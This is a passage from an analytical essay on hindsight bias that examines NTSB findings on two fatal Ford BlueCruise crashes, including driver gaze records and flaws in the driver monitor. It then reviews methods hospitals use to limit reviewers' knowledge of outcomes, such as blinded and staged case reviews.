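| 12 | 1,300 | The Honda comes into view. The driver is looking away. |
| 8 | 880 | A second warning sounds, again after at least 5 seconds of looking away. |
| 8 to 5 | 880 to 550 | Mostly unknown |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 550 to 390 | Console screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 390 to 350 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 to 180 | Console screen |
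| 1.6 to 1.2 | 180 to 130 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 to 20 | Console screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 20 to 0 | Road |

The driver looked at the road for at most four of the 12 seconds in which he could have seen the Honda. The car's console screen displayed directions to a charging station, and he told police that he was following them.

The NTSB gives two figures for how long the driver looked ahead in the last five seconds. In its factual chapter, the three glances at the road total "a maximum of 0.4 seconds". In its analysis they total about 1 second, although a later paragraph there returns to 0.4. The individual glances are listed as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, which add up to the higher figure. The longest single glance was 0.4 seconds. All these times are approximate because the camera system recorded his gaze only five times a second.

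The NTSB's total of 14 to 20 seconds that he looked away during the last 30 seconds also seems too high. It counts four seconds at the end and five to eight seconds before each warning. But the first warning came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. The records support at least 10 to 13 seconds, which is still a lot, and he may have looked away for longer during unrecorded stretches.

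The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The car's software had also rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence, because none of his looks at the screen lasted five seconds. If investigators had recovered only that rating and not the gaze record, his account would have seemed to have objective support.

In a still image from two seconds before impact, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. He may have been blinking or looking down at the screen, but he could also have been drowsy, which Ford had not designed this camera system to detect. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and sleep is unlikely because his gaze kept moving between the screen and the road.

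### When a driver could tell that the Honda had stopped

The Honda was visible for twelve seconds, but a driver would have needed longer to realise that it was stationary than to see it. The NTSB accepts this, and weighs several cues in arguing that the Ford's driver had an adequate opportunity. The street lighting and the Honda's own lights made the car easier to see. Sparse traffic at 9:48 p.m. made a stopped car less expected. A driver would have relied mainly on looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, to tell that the Honda was stationary.

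The NTSB doesn't calculate how early looming would have revealed the danger, but the geometry allows a rough estimate, which is not the NTSB's. A car of width W at distance D covers an angle of about W/D radians in the driver's view. If the driver is approaching at speed v and will arrive in t seconds, then D = vt, and the angle grows at a rate of W/(vt²). The growth therefore reaches a given rate r at this many seconds before impact:

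t = √(W / (v × r))

Suppose that an alert driver notices the growth in the car's apparent width when it reaches 0.003 radians per second, about a third of the moon's width each second, and a less sensitive driver notices it at 0.006. The NTSB gives no thresholds, so these are assumptions. For a car 1.8 metres wide approached at 33.4 metres per second (74.7 mph), the first driver would notice about 4.2 seconds before impact and the second about 3.0. These times do not depend heavily on the exact threshold, because they change only with its square root. To notice the growth 12 seconds before impact, a driver would have to be eight times as sensitive as the first.

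As at Williston, a driver would have needed roughly 400 feet to react and stop, a distance the Ford covered in about 3.6 seconds. A driver who noticed the looming 4.2 seconds before impact would have barely stopped in time, while one who noticed it at 3.0 seconds would still have hit the Honda, but at about 40 mph. The NTSB cites a study of rear-end crashes that put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Even the later of the two times supports the NTSB's statement that an attentive driver could "at least initiate an evasive action".

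Even without detecting looming, a driver who looked at the road regularly would have seen that the Honda was in the Ford's lane and getting nearer, since its image doubled in width between 12 and 6 seconds before impact. Flashing hazard lights would have been a better cue, because they could have alerted a driver to a problem long before the image grew noticeably.

The evidence about the lights conflicts. In its preliminary account, the NTSB reported that a witness said the Honda's tail or hazard lights were not on. In its final report, it wrote that she did not recall seeing any lights. The Ford driver didn't recall any either. But police video taken after the crash showed a hazard light flashing, and a stretched filament in one bulb showed that either a brake light or a parking light had been on at impact. The NTSB concluded that at least some of the lights were likely on. It said only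 that the hazard lights may have been on, which seems right.

The Ford's BlueCruise computer was designed to save images from the forward-facing camera for the two seconds before a crash. Those images might have settled the matter, but in San Antonio the computer saved nothing. Ford suggested that it had lost power. The NTSB pointed out that the car still had some power, because its hazard lights were flashing after the crash, but never found out why the images weren't saved.

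The witness's account is the best evidence that the Honda was avoidable. She was driving ahead of the Ford at an estimated 65 to 70 mph when she came upon the Honda and quickly changed lanes to the right. She said she had not jerked the wheel but had narrowly avoided a collision, so the 12 seconds were not easy even for a driver who reacted in time. She was also only one driver. A count of everyone who had passed the Honda would have been a better test, but nobody knows how many had or how long it had been there.

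Her swerve might have warned the Ford driver. She estimated that she swerved 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, and he was looking away for much of that time.

### Brief glances and rare hazards

The Ford driver's glances at the road were too short to help much. The car last sent data to Ford 6 seconds before impact, possibly because he looked up, since the program transmits data when a driver's gaze or warning status changes. If he did look up then, the Honda's image was growing at only 0.0015 radians per second, half the lower threshold. His first recorded glance came 3.6 seconds before impact, when the growth rate was between the two thresholds and there was barely room to stop.

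By the next glance, 1.6 seconds before the collision, the looming was strong, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hardly have touched the brake before impact. The NTSB counts the complete lack of braking or steering among the signs that the Ford driver was disengaged. That lack is weak evidence of what he saw in the last two glances, since he could have recognised the Honda in either and still not have had time to act. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

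The NTSB supports its view of these glances with the two video-clip studies in which viewers usually detected common hazards but missed most rare ones. Even when half the clips contained a hazard, older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds of video to detect it 80% of the time, and younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds. The San Antonio driver's longest glance was 0.4 seconds, and he had much less reason to expect a hazard. A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens is closer to real driving. Its participants looked at something inside the car, and a hazard began to develop only after they looked up, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. They took 2 seconds on average to respond after looking inside for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looking inside for less than 1.1 seconds. Some of the longer looks led to collisions, but none of the shorter ones did.

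This research helps explain why looking up briefly did not save him. It is less useful as a defence, because he chose to look at the road for only fractions of a second at a time. A driver who watched continuously would also have been surprised by a stopped car, but would have had several seconds to recover.

The driver's last three looks at the screen took up four of five seconds at almost 75 mph, after two longer looks that had each set off a warning. Each of the three was ordinary on its own, and shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA, the federal regulator, recommends to designers of in-car devices. But it is hard to defend the whole pattern as a reasonable rate of checking the road, and that would be just as true if the lane had been empty.

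For San Antonio, the answer to all four questions is probably yes. The Honda was visible, a driver could have recognised that it was stationary, a driver paying ordinary attention would have noticed it, and there was time at least to slow down. The second answer is the least certain, and if the hazard lights were off, the margin is closer to three or four seconds than to 12.

### Philadelphia: a driver who was looking ahead

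At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old was driving a Ford at about 72 mph through a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking and killed both men. The NTSB estimated from a blood sample taken about three and a half hours later that the Ford driver's blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A separate test found cannabis, but the result is hard to interpret because the sample has no recorded collection time.

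The road curved, but the NTSB calculated that the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet away if no traffic blocked the view. The Ford would have covered that distance in about five seconds. On the same braking assumptions as before, a driver would have had about a second and a half to notice the Elantra and still stop at 72 mph, compared with about five seconds at 45 mph.

A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have reduced even that. Its driver swerved around the stopped vehicles and lost control. Two seconds before the crash, the Ford's sensors detected what was probably the Genesis in the centre lane, 24 feet beyond the back of the Elantra. At the NTSB's estimated speed of 48 to 49 mph, it would have passed the back of the Elantra about a third of a second earlier, so it must have left the Ford's lane at least about 2.3 seconds before impact. Nobody knows how much sooner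 it left, because the Ford kept only two seconds of this data. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until three seconds before impact, even a sober, attentive driver could not have stopped from 72 mph. Such a driver could still have taken the swerve as a warning and begun to slow down.

In its analysis, the NTSB says that an attentive driver "traveling at the posted speed limit" would likely have had enough time to respond. In its numbered finding, the NTSB says that this driver failed to respond "despite having adequate opportunity", and lists her speed among the reasons. Someone who reads only the finding could conclude that she had enough time at 72 mph, which the NTSB did not establish. The answer to the fourth question, whether noticing the signal would have left time to act, is probably yes at the 45 mph limit and uncertain at her speed.

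The case against her doesn't depend on those seconds, because she was driving 27 mph over the limit with roughly twice the presumptive level of alcohol in her blood. Both would have been just as wrong if the lane had been clear. The breach of the 1,000-foot rule on flight 1951 was also wrong regardless of the outcome. By late March 2026 prosecutors had charged her with DUI homicide, and the case had no trial date (Newsday, 2026).

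### What the phone test established

The Ford's monitor classified the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows a dark object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb around it. The NTSB thought it was probably a phone.

Investigators tested whether the monitor could misclassify a look at a phone as a look at the road. They put another driver in the same model of car and matched his position to the picture. They had him look at a phone held upright and then sideways on top of the wheel, and at markers on and just below the windshield. The monitor recorded "Front Windshield" both times he looked at the phone. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments.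 The camera sits below the phone and cannot detect that something is blocking the driver's view.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in Philadelphia. It proved that the monitor could make this mistake but could not show that it did so in the crash. Her phone records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no calls or texts when it happened. The NTSB had no access to the phone, so it could not tell whether she was using an app. Given this evidence, it is fair to call phone use "likely."

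A drunk driver may also look at the road without taking it in. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on the consumer website CarComplaints, reports that the driver told a state trooper she might have passed out. Her eyes were open in the picture, which makes it less likely that she had passed out at that moment.

Gaze data are better than data from the steering wheel sensor that Tesla used, because they at least record where the driver's eyes point. But they can still overstate or understate the driver's attention. In San Antonio, the raw record showed the driver looking away, but the software classified him as attentive. In Philadelphia, even the raw record showed the driver looking ahead, and only a still photograph raised doubts.

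### From looking away to complacency

The NTSB attributes both drivers' disengagement to "overreliance on and complacency with" the automation, though only partly in the Philadelphia crash. Cameras and blood tests cannot record overreliance or complacency, so the table separates the recorded evidence from the inferences.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Gaze on the console for 4 of the last 5 seconds, and two earlier warnings | Gaze towards the windshield for 5 seconds, an object in the hand, one earlier warning, and alcohol |
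| Inferred about attention | Distraction by the navigation display | Probable distraction by a phone |
| Inferred about the cause | Overreliance and complacency | Overreliance and complacency, together with impairment |
| Other possible causes | The difficulty of following directions, or a false belief about what the car would do | Alcohol, or a habit of using a phone in any car |

In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB relied partly on evidence that the driver understood the system. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. On this view, he knew he had to watch the road but still trusted the car.

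The driver may not have known that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking when the sensors mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but according to the NTSB it does not specifically mention this exception. After thousands of miles behind moving traffic, he could have come to believe that the car slows for whatever is ahead. The Asiana trainee had a similar gap in his knowledge of the autothrottle, and in both cases long experience without a failure would have made the gap harder to discover.

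The driver was still responsible for watching the road, as the manual stated. A mistaken belief about the cruise control would make his trust easier to understand, but it would not excuse looking at the screen for four seconds out of five.

The inference of complacency is weaker for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB did not interview the driver and could not determine how familiar she was with the car or BlueCruise. It inferred complacency from one earlier warning and from "the manner in which she likely used her phone to avoid receiving distraction alerts". This wording implies that she meant to avoid the alerts. She may have learned that the monitor could not detect a phone at the top of the wheel, but she may also have held it there because it was convenient. The NTSB later writes that lack of familiarity with the system "was not a factor" in either crash, but it could not have known this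 about the Philadelphia driver.

Her data also give some reason to doubt that automation drew her attention from the road. BlueCruise had been in hands-free mode for only the last 86 seconds. In three samples from shortly before it engaged, when the car was travelling at about 77 mph, her gaze was off the road. These samples may not be valid, because the camera is meant to track gaze only while BlueCruise is engaged. If they are valid, she was looking away and speeding before the system took over the steering.

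Comparisons with other driving would make both drivers' behavior easier to judge. Field studies that the NTSB cites found that people handle devices more and look away for longer with partial automation than when driving manually. This makes it plausible that BlueCruise contributed, but the studies cannot show how either driver would have driven without it. Ford was already collecting data on gaze warnings from a random selection of its cars. Those data could show how often drivers get two warnings within 21 seconds on trips that end safely, but the NTSB's report does not include that figure. Earlier on the San Antonio trip, the driver had twice responded within two seconds to a prompt to put his hands on the wheel, so he had not been ignoring the system all evening.

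In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted." If she expects this of herself, a driver who gets distracted is probably not unusually complacent. Her remark could also count against the driver, since she foresaw the risk and left the function off.

### The findings against Ford and the regulator

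The NTSB found that Ford's monitor did not effectively prevent distraction, because it let brief glances at the road restart its count of time spent looking away and could not distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. The NTSB compared the system with the requirements of Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme. For full marks, a monitor must warn after three seconds of looking away instead of five. It must also warn when shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road restarts that count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to restart it.

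It is uncertain whether a stricter monitor would have saved the Honda's driver. With a three-second limit, the second warning would have come about two seconds sooner, but the Ford's driver had looked away again after each warning he got. The comparison also involves some hindsight, because the protocol that the NTSB cites dates from October 2025 and the Ford was a 2022 model. The monitor's flaws were easier to foresee. Ford knew that a 0.2-second glance restarted the count, and the phone test took investigators one day in a parked car.

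Ford also let drivers use BlueCruise without its speed assistance, which caps cruising speed based on the posted limit. Even with the assistance on, drivers could set a speed 20 mph above the limit, so the Philadelphia driver could have done 65 in the 45 mph zone. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking during hands-free driving. The concern is reasonable, but neither driver had switched the braking off, so that option explains neither crash. The braking system never identified the stopped cars as threats with enough confidence to act. Ford said it would not expect current systems to do so at night and at highway speed.

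Some of Ford's choices compare well with Tesla's. Hands-free mode works only on approved highways, and Ford used a camera to monitor drivers, where Tesla had relied on the steering wheel. The NTSB credited Ford with both measures, which it had been asking other carmakers to adopt since 2017.

The criticism of NHTSA depends less on hindsight. The NTSB had asked for standard crash data from partly automated cars in 2017 and for performance standards for driver monitoring in 2020. By March 2026 the US had neither, and in 2025 NHTSA had dropped a plan to consider requiring more automation data. It had also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to stop drunk driving. NHTSA has, however, adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, which most new cars must meet from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between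 62 and 90 mph the brakes only have to activate, but the NTSB calculated that braking from 146 feet away would slow a car from 74 mph to about 39 mph.

Poor reporting makes it hard to know how common such crashes are. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Its cars did not transmit data on airbag deployment. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. The NTSB thinks much of the gap comes from Tesla's ability to detect crashes remotely, so these numbers can't be used to compare how attentive the companies' drivers are.

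Despite these findings, the NTSB left driver monitoring and NHTSA out of both statements of probable cause. It had named driver monitoring as a contributing factor at Mountain View and NHTSA as one at Delray Beach. In San Antonio the contributing factors are the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia they are the driver's speed and the poor integration of Ford's speed assistance with BlueCruise (NTSB). The omission of driver monitoring is more surprising in San Antonio, because the NTSB had concluded that the monitor gave no warning about that driver's pattern of glances.

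The NTSB recommended that Ford fix the driver monitor in new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and set tighter limits on speeding. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitors, crash data and automatic crash notification. It also asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for all carmakers. None of the six new recommendations was for drivers to pay more attention.

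The public accounts were simpler than the report. In its press release, the NTSB (2026) said that overreliance had contributed to both crashes and did not mention alcohol. But a Ford spokesperson, in a statement published by ArcaMax, called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". She promised that Ford would take the recommendations seriously and said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The NTSB did rule out mechanical defects in the cars, but it criticized the design, and the BlueCruise computer in San Antonio had failed to record the crash. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver was the one with alcohol in his blood. The alcohol may explain why his car was standing in the lane, but it doesn't explain why the Ford's driver was looking at a screen.

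## Hospital reviews that limit knowledge of the outcome

In ten focus groups in England and Wales, 31 mental health clinicians discussed the risks in the same patient's case. Halfway through, the researchers told some groups that the patient had died by suicide, some that the patient had killed someone, and the rest that nothing bad had happened.

*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the work, describes how clinicians' views of a patient's case changed once they learned the outcome. Clinicians told of a killing began to point out passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those told of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the danger to other people, and those told that nothing had gone wrong thought much better of the patient's original care plan. But the clinicians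 kept to the plans they had favoured themselves, though with less conviction when the outcome surprised them. The finished study, *A qualitative study examining mental health clinicians’ risk-related opinions* (2026), adds that their forecasts had varied widely before they knew the outcome. It had only about three groups per outcome, so it can show how people reinterpret a case to fit its outcome but not how strong the effect is.

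Medicine is the best-studied setting for this problem because hospitals review cases constantly. At the five English hospital trusts in *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy*, a senior clinician generally screened the records of every death. Reviewers also work mainly from written notes, which someone can cut off before the outcome, whereas the wreck of an aircraft reveals the outcome to anyone who examines it.

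Researchers and hospitals have tried seven ways of limiting the effect of the outcome, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Technique | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reviewers about the bias | Mock jurors and psychiatrists | Failed with the jurors. The psychiatrists still showed bias in their risk ratings. |
| Arguing for other outcomes | Neuropsychologists and students | Reduced the bias, but asking students for many arguments increased it. |
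| Hiding the outcome | Psychiatrists | Lower risk ratings, but no clear change in findings of negligence |
| Revealing the file in stages | Mental health clinicians | They kept to their plans, but there was no comparison group. |
| Mixing in cases that ended well | Hospital reviewers | In use, but without a comparison of verdicts with and without it |
| Asking a fresh group | Mock jurors and psychiatrists | Shows how large the bias is, which is not the same as removing it |
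| Adding a second reviewer | Hospital reviewers | Mixed results on reliability |

### Warnings and counter-arguments

The easiest technique is to tell reviewers about hindsight bias and ask them to judge only by what people knew at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with mock jurors, who considered whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. Among jurors asked to decide before any flood, 76% thought one too unlikely to justify the precautions. Among those told that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent for not taking them. The figure was almost the same, 56%, among jurors who were also warned about hindsight bias.

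In an online experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read two hospital charts and rated how dangerous each patient had been on release. About half knew that one patient had then shot himself and the other had stabbed a man to death. All were reminded to rely only on the chart, yet those who knew the outcomes rated the risks higher. They were not significantly more likely to find the care negligent. The experiment had no group without the reminder, so the reminder may still have reduced the bias a little. Members of a forensic psychiatry association showed no significant hindsight bias, perhaps because lawyers and judges often challenge their reasoning.

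A warning costs a few minutes, plus the risk that a panel will think it has dealt with the problem.

A better technique is to have reviewers list the ways the case could have turned out, with a reason from the record for each, before they judge anyone. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) tested this on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told the correct diagnosis and then estimated how probable they would have thought each one beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to give one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Roese and Vohs, in their 2012 review *Hindsight Bias*, also conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

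Reviewers probably need to list only one or two ways the event could have gone differently. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that students who had to list ten alternative outcomes showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and concluded that the actual outcome must have been likely.

The neuropsychologists were reconstructing their own estimates, though, not judging a colleague, and the exercise addresses hindsight bias rather than outcome bias. A reviewer may write down good reasons why a low oxygen reading could have come from a loose sensor, agree that the reading was ambiguous, and still want to punish the nurse because the patient died.

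### Hiding the ending

Outcome blinding goes further by having someone who knows the outcome remove everything after the last decision under review, along with clues such as a complaint letter. The reviewer then judges the care from what remains. The psychiatrists who read the charts without the outcomes reviewed them this way, and they rated the risks lower than those who knew the outcomes.

Researchers who study medical records also worry that knowing the outcome will bias their judgement. Doctors use the HEART score to estimate the danger to a patient with chest pain, partly by judging how suspicious the patient's history sounds. A researcher who knows that the patient went on to have a heart attack may score an unclear history as "highly suspicious", according to *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*. The score then appears to predict outcomes better than it does.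 Similarly, an investigator who knows that an accident followed can see a clear warning in an ambiguous display.

Blinding has two drawbacks. When the notes lack detail, the outcome is evidence about what a doctor did, and a blinded reviewer loses it. A blinded reviewer also can't easily say whether acting earlier would have helped, because the answer often depends on what the patient turned out to have.

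Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Learning from Deaths Policy* (2024) defines a mortality review as one "triggered only by the death of a patient", so reviewers know the patient died even if someone has edited the outcome out of the file.

The organiser can limit what reviewers know about the outcome by adding similar patients who recovered, cutting all the files off at the same point and telling reviewers the proportion of each outcome. In *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, mental health professionals judged a fictitious case after hearing that it came from an audit with equal numbers of suicides and non-suicides, so they could not infer the outcome from the case's inclusion.

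Mixing deaths with cases where the patient survived also provides a comparison that most of the accident reports lacked. Suppose reviewers find that staff were slow to call a doctor in 12 of 20 deaths and in 10 of 20 cases where the patient survived. The delay may still be worth fixing, but it hardly distinguishes the staff whose patients died from the staff whose patients lived.

Some researchers review the care of both patients who survived and patients who died. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* covers 390 consecutive patients from both groups who deteriorated on a ward. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* includes a small number of survivors for context. Neither team tested whether including both groups makes reviewers fairer. In *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, Fernainy, Frederickson and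 Menendez (2026) recommend that surgeons discuss good results as well as complications and ask whether the good results came about for the right reasons, but they did not test this.

*Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* argues that outcomes could not have swayed its expert reviewers, because most of the faults they found had harmed nobody. That is a fair answer to outcome bias in the harmless cases, but it doesn't address hindsight bias, since a reviewer who knows the final diagnosis can overestimate how obvious it was even when the patient is fine.

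Mixing survivors' files with those of patients who died adds work, and including one survivor for every death doubles the number of files to review. Hospitals may also need permission to open the files of patients who never complained. The review of the 390 patients needed approval from a confidentiality group as well as an ethics committee.

### A missed alarm, reviewed in stages

In a staged review, the reviewer gets the file in pieces, in the order events happened and with the outcome last, and records a judgement on each piece before seeing the next.

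In a hypothetical case, a nurse is looking after eight surgical patients overnight. Each wears a finger sensor, and a monitor sounds an alarm if the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. A coordinator who knows how the night ended prepares the case file, and a nurse from another hospital reviews it.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:00 p.m. | Handover notes, staffing and the alarm log. Of the last 40 alarms, 38 came from loose sensors. | A nurse should go to a continuing alarm within five minutes. Brief alarms can wait for the next round. |
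| 2. 12:30 a.m. | An alarm at bed 3 stops after 15 seconds. The nurse does not go. | Acceptable. Chance of a real problem: 5%. |
| 3. 2:10 a.m. | An alarm at bed 6 stops after 20 seconds. The nurse is helping another patient to the toilet. | Would leave bed 6 until the next round. Chance of a real problem: 5%. |
| 4. 2:10 to 2:39 a.m. | The nurse does not go to bed 6. | Acceptable, for the same reason as at 12:30. |
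| 5. 2:40 a.m. | The alarm at bed 6 sounds again and continues. The nurse is preparing a routine drug. | Would stop and go now. Chance of a real problem: 50%. |
| 6. 2:40 to 2:52 a.m. | The nurse finishes preparing the drug and reaches bed 6 after 12 minutes. | Too slow |
| 7. The ending | The patient in bed 6 had stopped breathing, and died. | Any change to an earlier judgement, and the new fact that justifies it |

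At stage 7 the reviewer will probably feel that the alarm at 2:10 was a clear warning. But she has already written that it had a 5% chance of indicating a real problem, and she accepted the same response to the same kind of alarm at bed 3. The death is not a reason to change either judgment. But if the last part of the file included a colleague's statement that she had told the nurse at midnight that the patient in bed 6 was unusually drowsy, the reviewer could properly lower the rating, because the nurse knew that at the time.

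The criticism of the 12 minutes still stands, because the reviewer set a five-minute limit before she knew there would be a continuing alarm, and called the response too slow before she knew that anyone had died. She still needs to know the outcome to work out whether a nurse who arrived at 2:45 could have saved the patient. This gives a staged review an advantage over permanent blinding, because the reviewer can use the outcome once she has written down her earlier answers.

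The file includes the alarm at bed 3 on purpose, because if the coordinator stopped the story only at moments that turned out to matter, each stop would be a hint. Some hindsight can still affect the file, since the coordinator knows the ending and chooses what goes into each stage. A second person who doesn't know the ending could choose the stopping points from the log, but that would add work to an already slow method.

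The evidence for staging is indirect. The focus groups were nearly a test of it on clinicians, who kept to their own plans after hearing the outcome. But no group heard the outcome at the start, so the study can't show that they kept to their plans because they had committed to them early. There is better evidence for keeping a written record, since people misremember their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth found with forecasts about Nixon's visits. *Hindsight Bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that instructing a jury doesn't help and that people have to write down their predictions in advance. Some forensic scientists recommend a similar procedure, linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner documents a sample from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's.

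When reviewers ask why someone missed something visible, they can also look at a record of the operator's gaze. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched blurry pictures for people while a device tracked their eyes. Evaluators of the searchers' performance showed less hindsight bias when they could see where the searchers had looked. Searching blurry pictures is very different from working on a hospital ward, but reviewers could easily try the idea where a camera has already recorded the operator's gaze, as in the Ford crashes.

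### Fresh estimates and second reviewers

A reviewer can write up the case as it stood at the moment of decision, give it to perhaps ten clinicians who have similar training and don't know the outcome, and ask what they would do and how likely they think each outcome is. The reviewer has to ask them rather than guess their answers, because students in Fischhoff's experiments who knew an outcome were bad at guessing what people who didn't know it would say.

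Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe a case where limiting reviewers' knowledge of the outcome would help. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel, discussed it with her, and suggested trying constipation medicine first, which would spare her a scan. She came back the next day with a bowel blocked by a hernia and needed surgery. Most of a panel of experts would have called this a delayed diagnosis if a blocked hernia had been likely on the first day. If it had been very unlikely, waiting could have been good practice. The verdict therefore depends on how likely a blocked hernia was on the first day, and everyone on the panel already knew that she had one.

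Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, give a reason to focus on that probability. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, harmful outcomes made participants think the harm had been more probable, which made them judge the person more negligent and culpable. Of the three remedies they tested, some were promising and others failed. The participants were lay people, and the research concerned criminal law. But if much of the harshness comes from overestimating the probability of harm, using estimates from people who don't know the outcome should reduce it.

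Asking ten clinicians gives only a rough estimate. If three of them would have ordered the scan, the true share among all such doctors could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. That is enough to refute a claim that any competent doctor would have ordered it, but not to show whether most would. The write-up can also introduce bias, because whoever writes it may know which facts turned out to matter.

Hospitals can also have a second reviewer read the same file independently. Zwaan and Singh cite one study suggesting that more reviewers give better estimates of how often care harms patients, and another in which two reviewers did no better than one. They suggest that reviewers grade their certainty, for example on a six-point scale, to show which judgments were close. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a Dutch study of hospital deaths, found that a second review tended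 to confirm that care had harmed a patient but not that the harm was preventable. Of these two judgments, preventability is closer to saying that someone should have noticed a problem.

A second reviewer who knows the outcome shares the first one's bias. Suppose each reviewer's score is off by about one point at random, and all of them score half a point too low because they know the patient died. Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the random error to about half a point but doesn't reduce the shared error. The second reviewer needs to be blinded to the outcome, or at least to work in stages, to help against hindsight bias.

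Second opinions can also be applied unevenly. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors reviewed deaths at hospitals where they had no previous connection. To reduce false positives, an expert then discussed with them every death they thought at all avoidable. This check is sensible because hindsight makes harsh judgements more likely, but lenient judgements did not get the same scrutiny.

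### Structured judgement review

English hospitals commonly use structured judgement review to review deaths. A trained clinician reads the notes, writes an explicit judgement on each phase of care, such as the first day after admission, and scores each phase from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Hutchinson (2013) explains that fixed criteria suit large audits but miss detail. Free-form clinical judgement captures that detail, but critics say that reviewers' judgements vary too much and may be biased. Structured review limits the variation and requires reviewers to justify what they write.

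None of this hides the outcome, and written reasons only partly protect against bias. In the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues, nearly all the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning, yet the comments were still more negative when the case ended badly. In a doctoral thesis on clinicians who rate care from case notes, Te (2022) found that the characteristics of the reviewers and patients explained little of the variation in ratings.

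Under Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Mortality Structured Judgement Review Tool*, reviewers pass a case to a higher-level review if the overall score is below 3, or if a problem in care led or probably led to harm. If knowing that the patient died leads a reviewer to score a borderline case 2 instead of 3, the case then goes to a senior colleague.

Since the method already divides care into phases, a hospital could turn it into a partly staged review by giving the reviewer the notes one phase at a time. The reviewer would still know that the patient had died, but not how or when things started to go wrong. This would probably reduce hindsight bias more than outcome bias.

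### The English framework for choosing what to investigate

Outcomes also influence which cases get reviewed. *Closing investigations* describes how the criteria for a full investigation under England's old Serious Incident Framework focused on harmful results such as "unexpected or avoidable death". If two nurses missed the same alarm, the one whose patient died was much more likely to face an investigation.

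The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced the Serious Incident Framework. The National Health Service (NHS) introduced it in August 2022 and made it mandatory for all NHS trusts from autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026). NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolishes the "Serious Incident" category and its threshold. Hospitals now choose which kinds of incident to study based on how much they can still learn from them. If they already understand a problem and are working on it, they need not investigate each new instance. Reviews under the framework must not apportion blame or determine whether an incident was preventable.

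The severity of the outcome still affects which incidents are investigated, though less than before. The September 2025 version of NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) still requires a full investigation of any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. Someone who knows that the patient died must first make that judgement, and the Dutch research suggests that another reviewer might well disagree. The same version no longer requires an automatic investigation of "Never Events", which are incidents on a national list that hospitals are supposed to be able to prevent.

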